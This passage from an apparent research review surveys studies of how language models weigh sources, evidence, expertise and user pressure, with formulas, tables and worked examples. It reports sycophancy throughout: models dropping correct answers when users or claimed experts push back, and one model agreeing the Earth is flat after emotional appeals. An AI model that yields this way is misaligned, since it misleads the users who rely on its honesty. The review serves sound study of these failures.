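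Models hardly take reliability into account when the named source is a real news outlet. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news outlet had given a particular figure and asked again. The 132 outlets varied independently in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of existing ratings. Over nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. In matched comparisons, models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51 to 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models did no better.

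The results probably differ from those with invented sources because the tasks differed. Schuster and colleagues' models compared two claims side by side, had no prior information about the subject, and could distinguish a government agency from an anonymous user. In this study, all the sources were news outlets, and each model received one source at a time, after it had already given its own answer.

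Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each outlet before reconsidering. These ratings correlated with the outlets' measured reliability at 0.41, so they partly tracked it. The models' changes to their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with measured reliability. The models therefore misjudged some outlets and only partly used their own ratings. The 0.46 may overstate how much they used them, because an implausible figure could have both lowered the rating and made the model less likely to change its answer.

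## Framing against quality of evidence

An experiment that changes only the name attached to a claim can show that sources influence a model, but not whether they influence it more than the evidence given for the claim. To compare the two, researchers have to vary the evidence as well. The experiments below do this in prompts, so they test how models use sources and evidence in context.

### Relevance and the win rate

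Wan and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. They had GPT-4 write questions that websites answer differently, searched Google for pages on both sides, and kept the passage from each page that best matched the question. For Llama 2 Chat, this left 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge a paragraph only by its text.

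Each prompt contained one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, and told the model to use only those texts. The win rate of a "yes" paragraph $p$ on question $q$ is

$$WR(p,q)=\frac{1}{|N_q|}\sum_{n\in N_q}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,n,q)=\text{yes}\big],$$

where $N_q$ is the set of opposing paragraphs and $f$ is the model's answer. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and required at least five opponents. If a paragraph linking aspartame to cancer meets six opponents, that makes 12 contests, and nine "yes" answers give it a win rate of 75%.

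A paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win rate in every model except GPT-4, while its readability and range of vocabulary did not. This fits the editing results described earlier, in which adding an opening sentence that named the question helped, but adding references or making the tone neutral did not. The researchers compared each edit with a control edit that added the words "Thanks for reading!" Repeating words from the question also did much better than the control.

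Some of these edits also made a paragraph's answer easier to find. One added a sentence stating the answer outright, which would help any reader who has to reply yes or no. But the opening sentence that only named the question, without answering it, also helped. The study provides less evidence about argument quality, because no one rated how sound the paragraphs' reasoning was.

### Style in a prompt and style in training

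These results seem to conflict with the finding that Llama 2 7B, after finetuning on conflicting biographies, favored the newspaper version over the novel version. One explanation is that pages Google returns for the same question already resemble each other, so making one of them more neutral changes much less than turning a novel into a news report.

The task also differs, because a prompt gives the model the question and both texts to search for an answer, while finetuning requires it to store a fact before anyone asks about it. The model may store facts more easily from plain, formal prose. The edits could also have had side effects, since a list of references adds words that don't answer the question.

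Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the conflicting biographies in a prompt. If the preference for newspapers disappeared, it would probably come from how models learn. If it remained, the web paragraphs were probably too similar to reveal it.

### How far one result moves a model

A newer test removes style almost entirely. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data, such as the claim that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. A model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, all in the same format, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

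The weight of evidence of result $k$ is the change it makes in the log-odds. In decibans, it is

$$w_k = 10\log_{10}\frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{p_{k-1}/(1-p_{k-1})},$$

where $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ are the model's probabilities before and after reading the result. If a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4, and the weight is $10\log_{10}4 \approx 6$ decibans.

The models responded to content, on average raising their probabilities after supporting results, lowering them after refuting results, and changing them little after inconclusive ones. But the changes were too large. The researchers compared them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true and summarized the comparison as a slope, where 1 means that the changes were the right size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13. Its 6-deciban update should therefore have been about 0.8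 decibans, which would have moved its probability from 50% to only 54.5%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, though less. After the researchers trained the Qwen model to give accurate probabilities, its slope was 0.89.

In the genetics data, all the models also gave too much weight to results that concerned the same genetic variant as the hypothesis but bore only indirectly on it. This resembles the reliance on relevance in the web paragraphs, since a result can share a hypothesis's subject without being much evidence for it. Igoe and colleagues did not vary who reported a result or how it was reported, but they suggest using the same measure to study conflicts of interest and institutional affiliations.

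### Good and bad reasons for the same answer

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions along with either a sound explanation or an unsound one that still reached the correct answer. The unsound explanations relied on things like guesswork or a vague memory for science questions, and contained faulty steps for mathematics questions. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly when it also had to state its confidence.

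| Model and subject | No explanation | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 67% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, science | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 8% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 24% | 97% | 54% |

On science questions, a guess helped almost as much as a proper explanation, though GPT-4o's average stated confidence was lower after unsound explanations (90%) than after sound ones (99%). In mathematics, the quality of the reasoning strongly affected GPT-4o's answers. The model may have detected the faulty steps and rejected the result, or followed them to a different result.

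The researchers also varied how reliable the evidence appeared. Both models reported higher confidence but answered less accurately when the evidence came from a reputable authority than when it came from an anonymous post. Evidence from recent work or controlled experiments raised both confidence and accuracy. All the texts contained the correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether a reputable source would lead the models to accept a wrong one.

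### Impossible statistics in a sound-looking study

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check the numbers in an argument. Their prompts contained a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. An analyst gave either a bare claim or a description of a study. Two versions of the study had the same methods and sample size, but one reported impossible statistics.

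For example, the analyst might report that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03%. The usual formula gives a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017,$$

so the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the one reported would require about 8 million customers.

The Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ moves from the average of the other sources, $c$, towards the analyst's figure, $a$:

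$$SPI=\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}.$$

In one case, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval looked suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55%, which gives an index of 0.82 to 0.91.

The next table gives average scores when all the other sources disagreed with the analyst. In the last two columns, the prompt also listed the exact statistical checks needed.

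| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

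Without the checklist, impossible statistics moved the models nearly as much as valid ones. With it, the gap between the two widened in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28, which suggests that the checklist did more than make models more skeptical in general. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it did only that, because the models that trusted the impossible statistics much less also trusted the valid ones less. But a user who could write such a checklist would already know what was wrong with the statistics.

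When the models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they identified the impossible interval in 95 to 100% of reviews, but they identified an impossible p-value in a marketing study in at most 23%. The main problem in the marketing case was therefore that most models didn't detect the flaw.

Some models correctly discounted flawed statistics when they could recognize the flaw. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement. In the customer scenario, the analyst's share with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 66% with valid statistics and 44% with either impossible statistics or none. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while the other three models gave the impossible statistics some credit.

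When the analyst gave a technical description of a method that didn't suit the question, it influenced the models little more than a bare claim did. So the models responded to whether a study's methods sounded appropriate, which is part of judging its quality, but they often missed impossible numbers.

### Credible sources for false claims

A model that already knows the answer could ignore both the source and the argument. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested this with questions that four open models had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. They added misleading text from a source of low, medium or high credibility, ranging from a friend to an academic paper. Some texts attached true statements about the correct answer to a wrong one. Others made only true statements about the wrong answer, such as facts about Leibniz when the correct answer was Newton.

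The researchers expected a fact to be more stable if the model also knew related facts. They scored this as

$$S=\hat{p}_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $\hat{p}_i$ is how often it answers related question $i$ correctly. A model that always gets the main question right, and gets three related ones right 90, 80 and 50% of the time, scores $(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5)^{1/3} \approx 0.71$.

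Misleading text lowered accuracy by 19 to 24% for the facts with the lowest scores, and by 12 to 15% for those with the highest. Accuracy fell further when the source was more credible, especially for facts with low scores. Source cues may therefore matter most where a model's knowledge is weak. However, the texts contained no real argument for the wrong answer, so the test can't show whether good reasons would have outweighed the source.

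Asking a model to reason before answering did not reliably limit the fall in accuracy. For Qwen3's high-scoring facts, reasoning increased the fall from 15% to 34%. Asking the model to reconsider after it had answered reduced the fall to 10%.

### Persuasion over several turns

Other researchers have tried to argue models out of correct answers in conversation. *The Earth is Flat because...* (2023) compared four kinds of appeal: repetition, logic, credibility and emotion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) repeated the test on six models, with variations. GPT-4o wrote persuasive messages arguing for false answers to yes-or-no questions. After each of four messages, the researchers asked the question again separately, so that a polite reply to the user wouldn't count as a changed answer.

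Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which the model started with the right answer and had switched to the wrong one by the fourth message. These are the scores for general factual questions:

| Model | Basic appeals | Speaker presented as a supervisor | Reworded politely | Reworded with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 82.5% | 79.6% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 31.6% | 42.4% | 43.1% |
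| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 5.0% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 27.4% | 21.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 66.4% |

Adding statistics made the false claims only slightly more persuasive. GPT-4o reworded the basic appeals both to add statistics and to make them polite, and the scores for the two versions differ by less than six points in every model, so most of the change from the basic appeals probably came from the rewording. The speaker's role mattered more in some models, but its effect was inconsistent. Presenting the speaker as a supervisor made Llama 3.3 70B easier to persuade and Mistral 7B harder.

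Huang and colleagues averaged their scores over the four appeals, so the scores don't show whether logic worked better than emotion. Even separate scores would not measure the effect of good reasoning, because every message argued for a false answer and a model would be right to ignore the invented statistics.

Larger models were not always harder to persuade. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored an average of 49.3% across three sets of questions, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 32.5%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade.

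Emotional framing can work on a reasoning model too. In a conversation reproduced in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed that the Earth is flat after the user made the dispute a matter of personal trust. Few beliefs are tied to as many others as the belief that the Earth is round, since navigation, time zones and astronomy all depend on it. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happens, and the model may have been playing along. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) made a more controlled comparison, presenting the same arguments with and without emotional language. Models broadly matched people's judgments of how convincing the arguments were, but missed subtler effects in individual cases.

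### Certain and secondhand wording

Adding a phrase like "I'm sure it's" to a question can change a model's answer. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou (2023) inserted 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or evidence into questions. Expressions of high certainty reduced accuracy by 7% compared with expressions of low certainty, while phrases that named evidence, such as "Wikipedia says it's", improved it. Zhou found a possible reason in a popular collection of training text, where question-and-answer sites tended to have expressions of uncertainty in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. The models may have been imitating such pages without judging how sure the speaker was.

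Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran a cleaner test with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model estimated the probability of a statement, then read one new piece of information and estimated it again. The new information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang measured movement in the expected direction as

$$s=(p_1-p_0)\,d,$$

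where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities before and after, and $d$ is 1 if the information supports the statement and −1 if it counts against it. Suppose wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, and the model then learns that people are throwing water at a festival nearby. If the probability of rain falls from 80 to 55%, $s$ is 25 points.

Across 15 combinations of model and set-up, information presented as learned moved the model's probability by an average of 16 to 29 points. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 combinations and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the models therefore discounted hearsay but were still influenced by it. The data record only the direction in which each fact should move a reader, so the right size for the discount is unknown. In seven combinations, hearsay also moved the probability in the wrong direction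 more often, which a simple discount can't explain.

### Crossing argument quality with standing

To compare the influence of argument quality and standing, a researcher could write a strong and a weak argument for the same claim and present each with high and low standing. The claim would have to be unfamiliar to the model, and the four texts would have to be equally long, relevant and clear about their conclusion. These invented results show how far each text might raise a model's belief, in decibans:

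| | High standing | Low standing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 9 | 6 |
| Weak argument | 5 | 1 |

The average effect of argument quality is $[(9-5)+(6-1)]/2 = 4.5$ decibans, and the average effect of standing is $[(9-6)+(5-1)]/2 = 3.5$. Standing adds slightly more to the weak argument (4 decibans) than to the strong one (3).

A researcher could reverse the order of the averages by making the two arguments more alike or the two sources more different, so the averages don't show that argument quality matters more. A better test would compare each effect with the size it should be. Suppose one source is right about yes-or-no claims 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. Their claims provide $10\log_{10}9 \approx 9.5$ and $10\log_{10}1.5 \approx 1.8$ decibans of evidence, a difference of 7.8. A model that treats them as only 3.5 decibans apart gives the sources' records too little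 weight. Researchers could test arguments the same way by using data whose evidential weight they can calculate.

Pradhan and Goley's experiment comes close to this design. It crosses valid and impossible statistics with the number of sources that agree, which is one aspect of a claim's standing. Inside Qwen 32B, the description of the study strongly affected the estimate when the analyst stood alone, but had almost no effect when most of the other sources agreed. The person reporting the statistics was always an analyst, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would accept worse statistics from someone more senior.

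Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, crossed the two factors directly. They challenged four models' views on 12 health claims, using four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and four kinds of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. Their score, Trust Elasticity, is

$$TE=\frac{d\,(s_1-s_0)}{a \times e},$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the model's positions on a seven-point scale before and after the challenge, $d$ makes a move towards the opposing claim positive, and $a$ and $e$ are the levels of authority and evidence, from 1 to 4.

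Dividing the shift by $a \times e$ makes strong challenges look weak. When a Reddit user challenged Grok-3 on the ketogenic diet, the score fell from 2.00 with a pilot study to 0.50 with a randomized trial. Multiplying each score by $a \times e$ gives a shift of two points in both cases, so the quality of the evidence made no difference. Some scores in the paper's appendix can't be right, because a score of 0.50 for the strongest combination would require a shift of eight points and the scale allows only six.

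The results for authority don't depend on that division. When Qi and Lerman averaged the original shifts across all kinds of evidence, all four models moved further towards accepting clearly false claims as the source became more authoritative. With the World Health Organization as the source, they moved by one to two points.

The experiment can't show that evidence matters less than authority, because the evidence was ambiguous. The description of the randomized trial mentioned a causal link between two things, such as stretching and athletic performance, but not whether stretching helped or harmed performance. So a better trial didn't necessarily give the model a better reason to change its answer. Stating the direction of each finding would remove the ambiguity.

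The same four texts could also serve as training documents. *Believe It or Not* varied how credible its documents appeared but not how strong their arguments were, so it did not test whether models internalize a well-argued claim more readily than a badly argued one. A researcher could finetune a separate copy of a model on many paraphrases of each text, then ask each copy about the claim in a fresh conversation.

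## Deference to experts and to users

In most of the experiments so far, the disputed claim came from a third party, such as a newspaper or an analyst, but it can also come from the user. A model that adopts a user's claim may be treating it as evidence, or it may just be agreeing with the user, which is sycophancy. Researchers often also use "sycophancy" for deference to an outside expert, so it is easy to confuse deferring to a user's opinion with deferring to someone's expertise.

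### One medical question under pressure

An exam question describes a 24-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who has taken no insulin for three days. His breath smells fruity, and his pulse and breathing are fast. The question asks what his urine will show. Option A, the right answer, is low pH, low bicarbonate, high ammonium and high potassium. Option C wrongly has high bicarbonate and normal ammonium. A researcher could push a model towards C, or at least away from A, in several ways:

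- The user gives an opinion: "I believe the right answer is C."
- The user gives the same opinion and claims to be a specialist.
- The prompt reports that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is C.
- After the model has answered A, the user objects without naming another answer.

Whether the model changes its answer depends on how far the pressure moves it and on how firmly it held A. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure these separately:

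$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{before}}-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. These invented probabilities show the calculation with natural logarithms:

| Prompt | Probability of A | Probability of C | Gap | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
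| No suggestion | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.95 | – |
| User believes C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.44 |
| Physician thinks C | 0.20 | 0.70 | −1.25 | 3.20 |

Only the physician's hint changes the answer here. A more confident model might start with probabilities of 0.96 for A and 0.01 for C, a log-odds gap of 4.56. The same shift of 3.20 would leave its answer at A, so the model would seem unaffected by the hint even though its log-odds had moved just as far.

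### Evidence for and against an effect of rank

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's claimed expertise has little effect on how often models yield to the user's opinion. They tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and put a user's wrong opinion before each question. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1%. In a further test, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert in a subject. Agreement varied by less than five percentage points across the three levels in six of the models, and rose from 51 to 58% in Pythia 6.9B.

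Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing 11 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying that a person of a given rank thought a certain answer was right. Without the added line, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions.

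| Who endorsed the answer | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model was less accurate even when a student endorsed the right answer, so the student's low rank may have made the model more likely to choose a different one.

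Other models gave stranger results. Qwen 2.5 14B gained 18 points on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and lost 6 when a physician did. The effect still depended on the endorser's rank, but a wrong hint shouldn't help at all, so the score without a hint probably understates what the model knew. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything first, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason. Their poor results therefore don't show that reasoning fails to protect against a wrong expert.

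*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models with the same medical ranks. On questions that a model had answered correctly, wrong hints from a physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, hints from a first-year student changed 68 answers, hints from a third-year student changed 117, and hints from a chief resident changed 291. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) also found that four instruction-tuned models conformed more to answers labeled as coming from human experts, even when those answers were wrong.

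### What explains the clash

Joswin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues described a user's competence instead of giving a recognized title, and they may not have matched the user's field to the question. Their users also vouched for their own expertise, which anyone can do.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with "they" in place of "I", which allows a test of that last explanation. The table shows how often each model agreed with the wrong opinion.

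| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
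| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

In the four instruction-tuned models, agreement rose by 6 to 11 points when a third person had more expertise, but not when the user did. The descriptions of competence were equivalent, so expertise can matter without an official title. Whether the expert is the user or someone else explains much of the conflict in the results. The kind of model also matters, since the three models without instruction tuning showed no consistent rise.

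Models yielded more to "I believe" than to "they believe" by an average of 13.6 points, but in Llama the difference shrank from 25 points for beginners to 10 for advanced experts.

Expertise still has a much smaller effect in these data than a physician's hint has on medical questions. Titles, a matching field and placing the hint after the question may all contribute to the difference, but none of these experiments varied them one at a time.

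Some of the agreement with users may not be deference. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") moved models at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did. Wang and colleagues had no such control, so their 63.7% probably includes the effect of seeing a letter just before choosing one. This doesn't affect their comparison of ranks, because every version named a letter.

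### Whether the right answer disappears

Wang and colleagues argue that expertise made no difference because models don't represent it internally. In Llama and Qwen, the average activations for the three levels of user expertise were very similar. But the researchers compared these levels using "I" prompts, where rank had little effect on the answers, so the comparison can't show that models lack a representation of authority in prompts where rank does affect their answers.

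Joswin and colleagues looked for the layer at which the answer in a physician's hint becomes more likely than the right one. They used a logit lens, which treats the activations in a middle layer as if they were the final ones, to compare the two answers. The switch came at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen3. The researchers call these late layers, though layer 17 is only about halfway through Llama's 32.

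Joswin and colleagues also trained probes on activations from prompts without hints to identify the letter of the right answer. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after that layer, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the right answer, and that a hint from someone of higher rank erases more of it.

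A simpler explanation is that the probes had learned to detect the letter the model was about to choose. Without hints, that letter was often correct, so the probes could score well. When the physician's hint changed the model's choice, the probes would detect the hinted letter and score below chance.

The diabetes question is evidence against complete erasure. When the researchers asked Gemma to reason in writing, it worked out that pH and bicarbonate would be low and ammonium high, with or without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then contradicted this reasoning by choosing C. Qwen3 changed a diagnosis to agree with the physician, attributing a baby's caramel-like smell to the wrong disease. These examples show that written reasoning doesn't always help, but the researchers don't report how often it does. Training a probe on prompts that include hints would be a better test of whether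 the model still represents the right answer.

### Verified sources and expert users

Newer models may resist users while still following outside sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. A note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" changed 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of the models, but only 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

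They compared this note with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. In GPT-5.4, the note raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. In Grok 4.20, the note raised it by 79.6 points and the user by 0.8. In Qwen3.5, the user's effect was 85% as large as the note's.

"Verified" is a stronger word than "pretty sure", so the wording could account for part of the difference. Kumar and Chopra therefore ran a version in which both speakers made an identical claim. The source still influenced all three models tested more than the user did, by 20 to 50 points. However, the prompt called the source a verified expert and the other speaker just the user. Separating the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of verification would require a test with a verified user.

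Kumar and Chopra also found one direction in the models' activations associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's. They removed each direction in turn, and the table shows the change in how often the models gave the endorsed wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | After a source's endorsement | After a user's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
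| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected the matching kind of endorsement. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions were very similar in every model (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.99). The researchers suggest that most of each direction encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder encodes who endorsed it.

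These results are evidence that models represent authority. They also show that a model trained not to flatter users may still accept a false claim in a search result.

### Yielding when unsure

A model that is unsure of its answer has a better reason to accept a suggestion. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, separated this from yielding as such. They asked seven models 3,185 questions on medical diagnosis, treatment, economics and business, repeating each question 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4, which answered a subset). They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers,

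$$H=-\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2\hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $a$. If a model chooses A every time, $H$ is 0. If it chooses A 70 times and C 30 times, $H$ is about 0.88 bits.

The researchers then asked each question with four options, offered a new wrong option after the model had answered, and recorded how often the model switched. These are the averages across the models:

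| Subject | All questions | Certain ($H=0$) | Uncertain ($H>0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Some models switched answers much more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain. GPT-5.4's rate on diagnosis questions hardly differed, at 16.6% when certain and 18.1% when uncertain.

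Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary tests overestimate sycophancy because they include uncertain answers. This is true on average, but the correction is only two or three points, so uncertainty explains little of the total sycophancy. Their measure of certainty is also imperfect, because a model with a 99.5% chance of giving one answer would still give it 100 times in a row about 61% of the time.

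It isn't clear that all the remaining cases are sycophancy either. In the main test, the user only asked the model to consider another option and didn't claim that it was right. Models generally switched more under stronger pressure, such as a message that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested the option. In Mistral and Qwen2.5, the added pressure mainly affected answers the model was certain of. In GPT-5.4, it mainly changed how steeply switching rose with uncertainty.

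### What post-training adds to pretraining

Pretraining could teach a model to defer, because people in ordinary text often accept what experts say. Post-training on human preferences could add to this if people reward agreement. In the standard theory of such training, a developer raises the expected reward $r$ while keeping the model close to its starting point. The odds of an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one then change by a factor of

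$$\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{disagree}}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If a model agrees 20% of the time before training and the difference in reward equals $\beta$, its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, or about 40%. If people reward corrections more, agreement falls. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result, that sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highly rewarded answers.

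To separate the two influences, researchers have to test the same model at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues did this with 13 versions of models from five families, including each family's base model, which had only completed pretraining. The base models already ranked sources, and a professor, for example, influenced them more than a stranger who was almost always wrong. Across ten such comparisons and four sets of questions, the same source had more influence on both the base model and the finished model in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training often widened the differences without reversing them. It also made models hold their answers more firmly, so a model that changed its answers less often was not necessarily less influenced by the sources.

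When the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," however, the base models mostly kept their answers. Most post-trained models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held correct answers and between 6 and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user named an alternative answer after the model had answered, the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence changed only 12 to 52% of answers when it came before the question.

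Preference training isn't always responsible for sycophancy. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in to users most after finetuning on example conversations, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, every stage of post-training made it worse. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found similarly mixed results across three model families and three tests of sycophancy. After finetuning on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. But models that had already undergone preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so human preferences may have had an indirect influence.

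Yang and colleagues also found that base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78% of the time. They used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. Base models produced more malformed replies in the longer test, which makes their scores less reliable.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise compared base and finished models, and found that misleading hints generally changed base models' answers much less. This result doesn't contradict the finding that base models already rank sources, because it measures changed answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to 741 checkpoints across 30 model lineages. It cites evidence that OLMo-2 began responding to suggested answers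 within a few billion tokens of pretraining.

The other experiments in this section can't separate the effects of the training stages. Most tested only finished models, and Wang and colleagues' base and instruction-tuned models came from different families.

### When deference is right

Most of these tests use only wrong suggestions, so any influence looks like a fault. A real expert is usually worth listening to. Suppose a physician answers four-option questions correctly with probability $r$, makes errors that fall evenly on the three wrong options, and judges independently of the model. The physician's endorsement should then move the model by

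$$\text{push}=\ln\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

For a physician who is right 90% of the time, this is $\ln 27 \approx 3.30$. For a student who is right 40% of the time, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In the diabetes example, the model's gap was 1.95, so it should switch to C for the physician but not for the student. The firmer model, with a gap of 4.56, should keep A in both cases, provided its confidence is justified. Deferring more to people of higher rank can therefore be correct even when it leads to a wrong answer on a particular question.

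Mammen and colleagues also tested correct endorsements, so their data allow a rough estimate of the benefit. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose 38.1 points when the physician was right and fell 35.6 points when the physician was wrong. Its accuracy would therefore improve overall if physicians were right more than about 48% of the time, and would rise by about 31 points if they were right 90% of the time. This assumes that physicians do equally well on the questions the model finds easy and hard.

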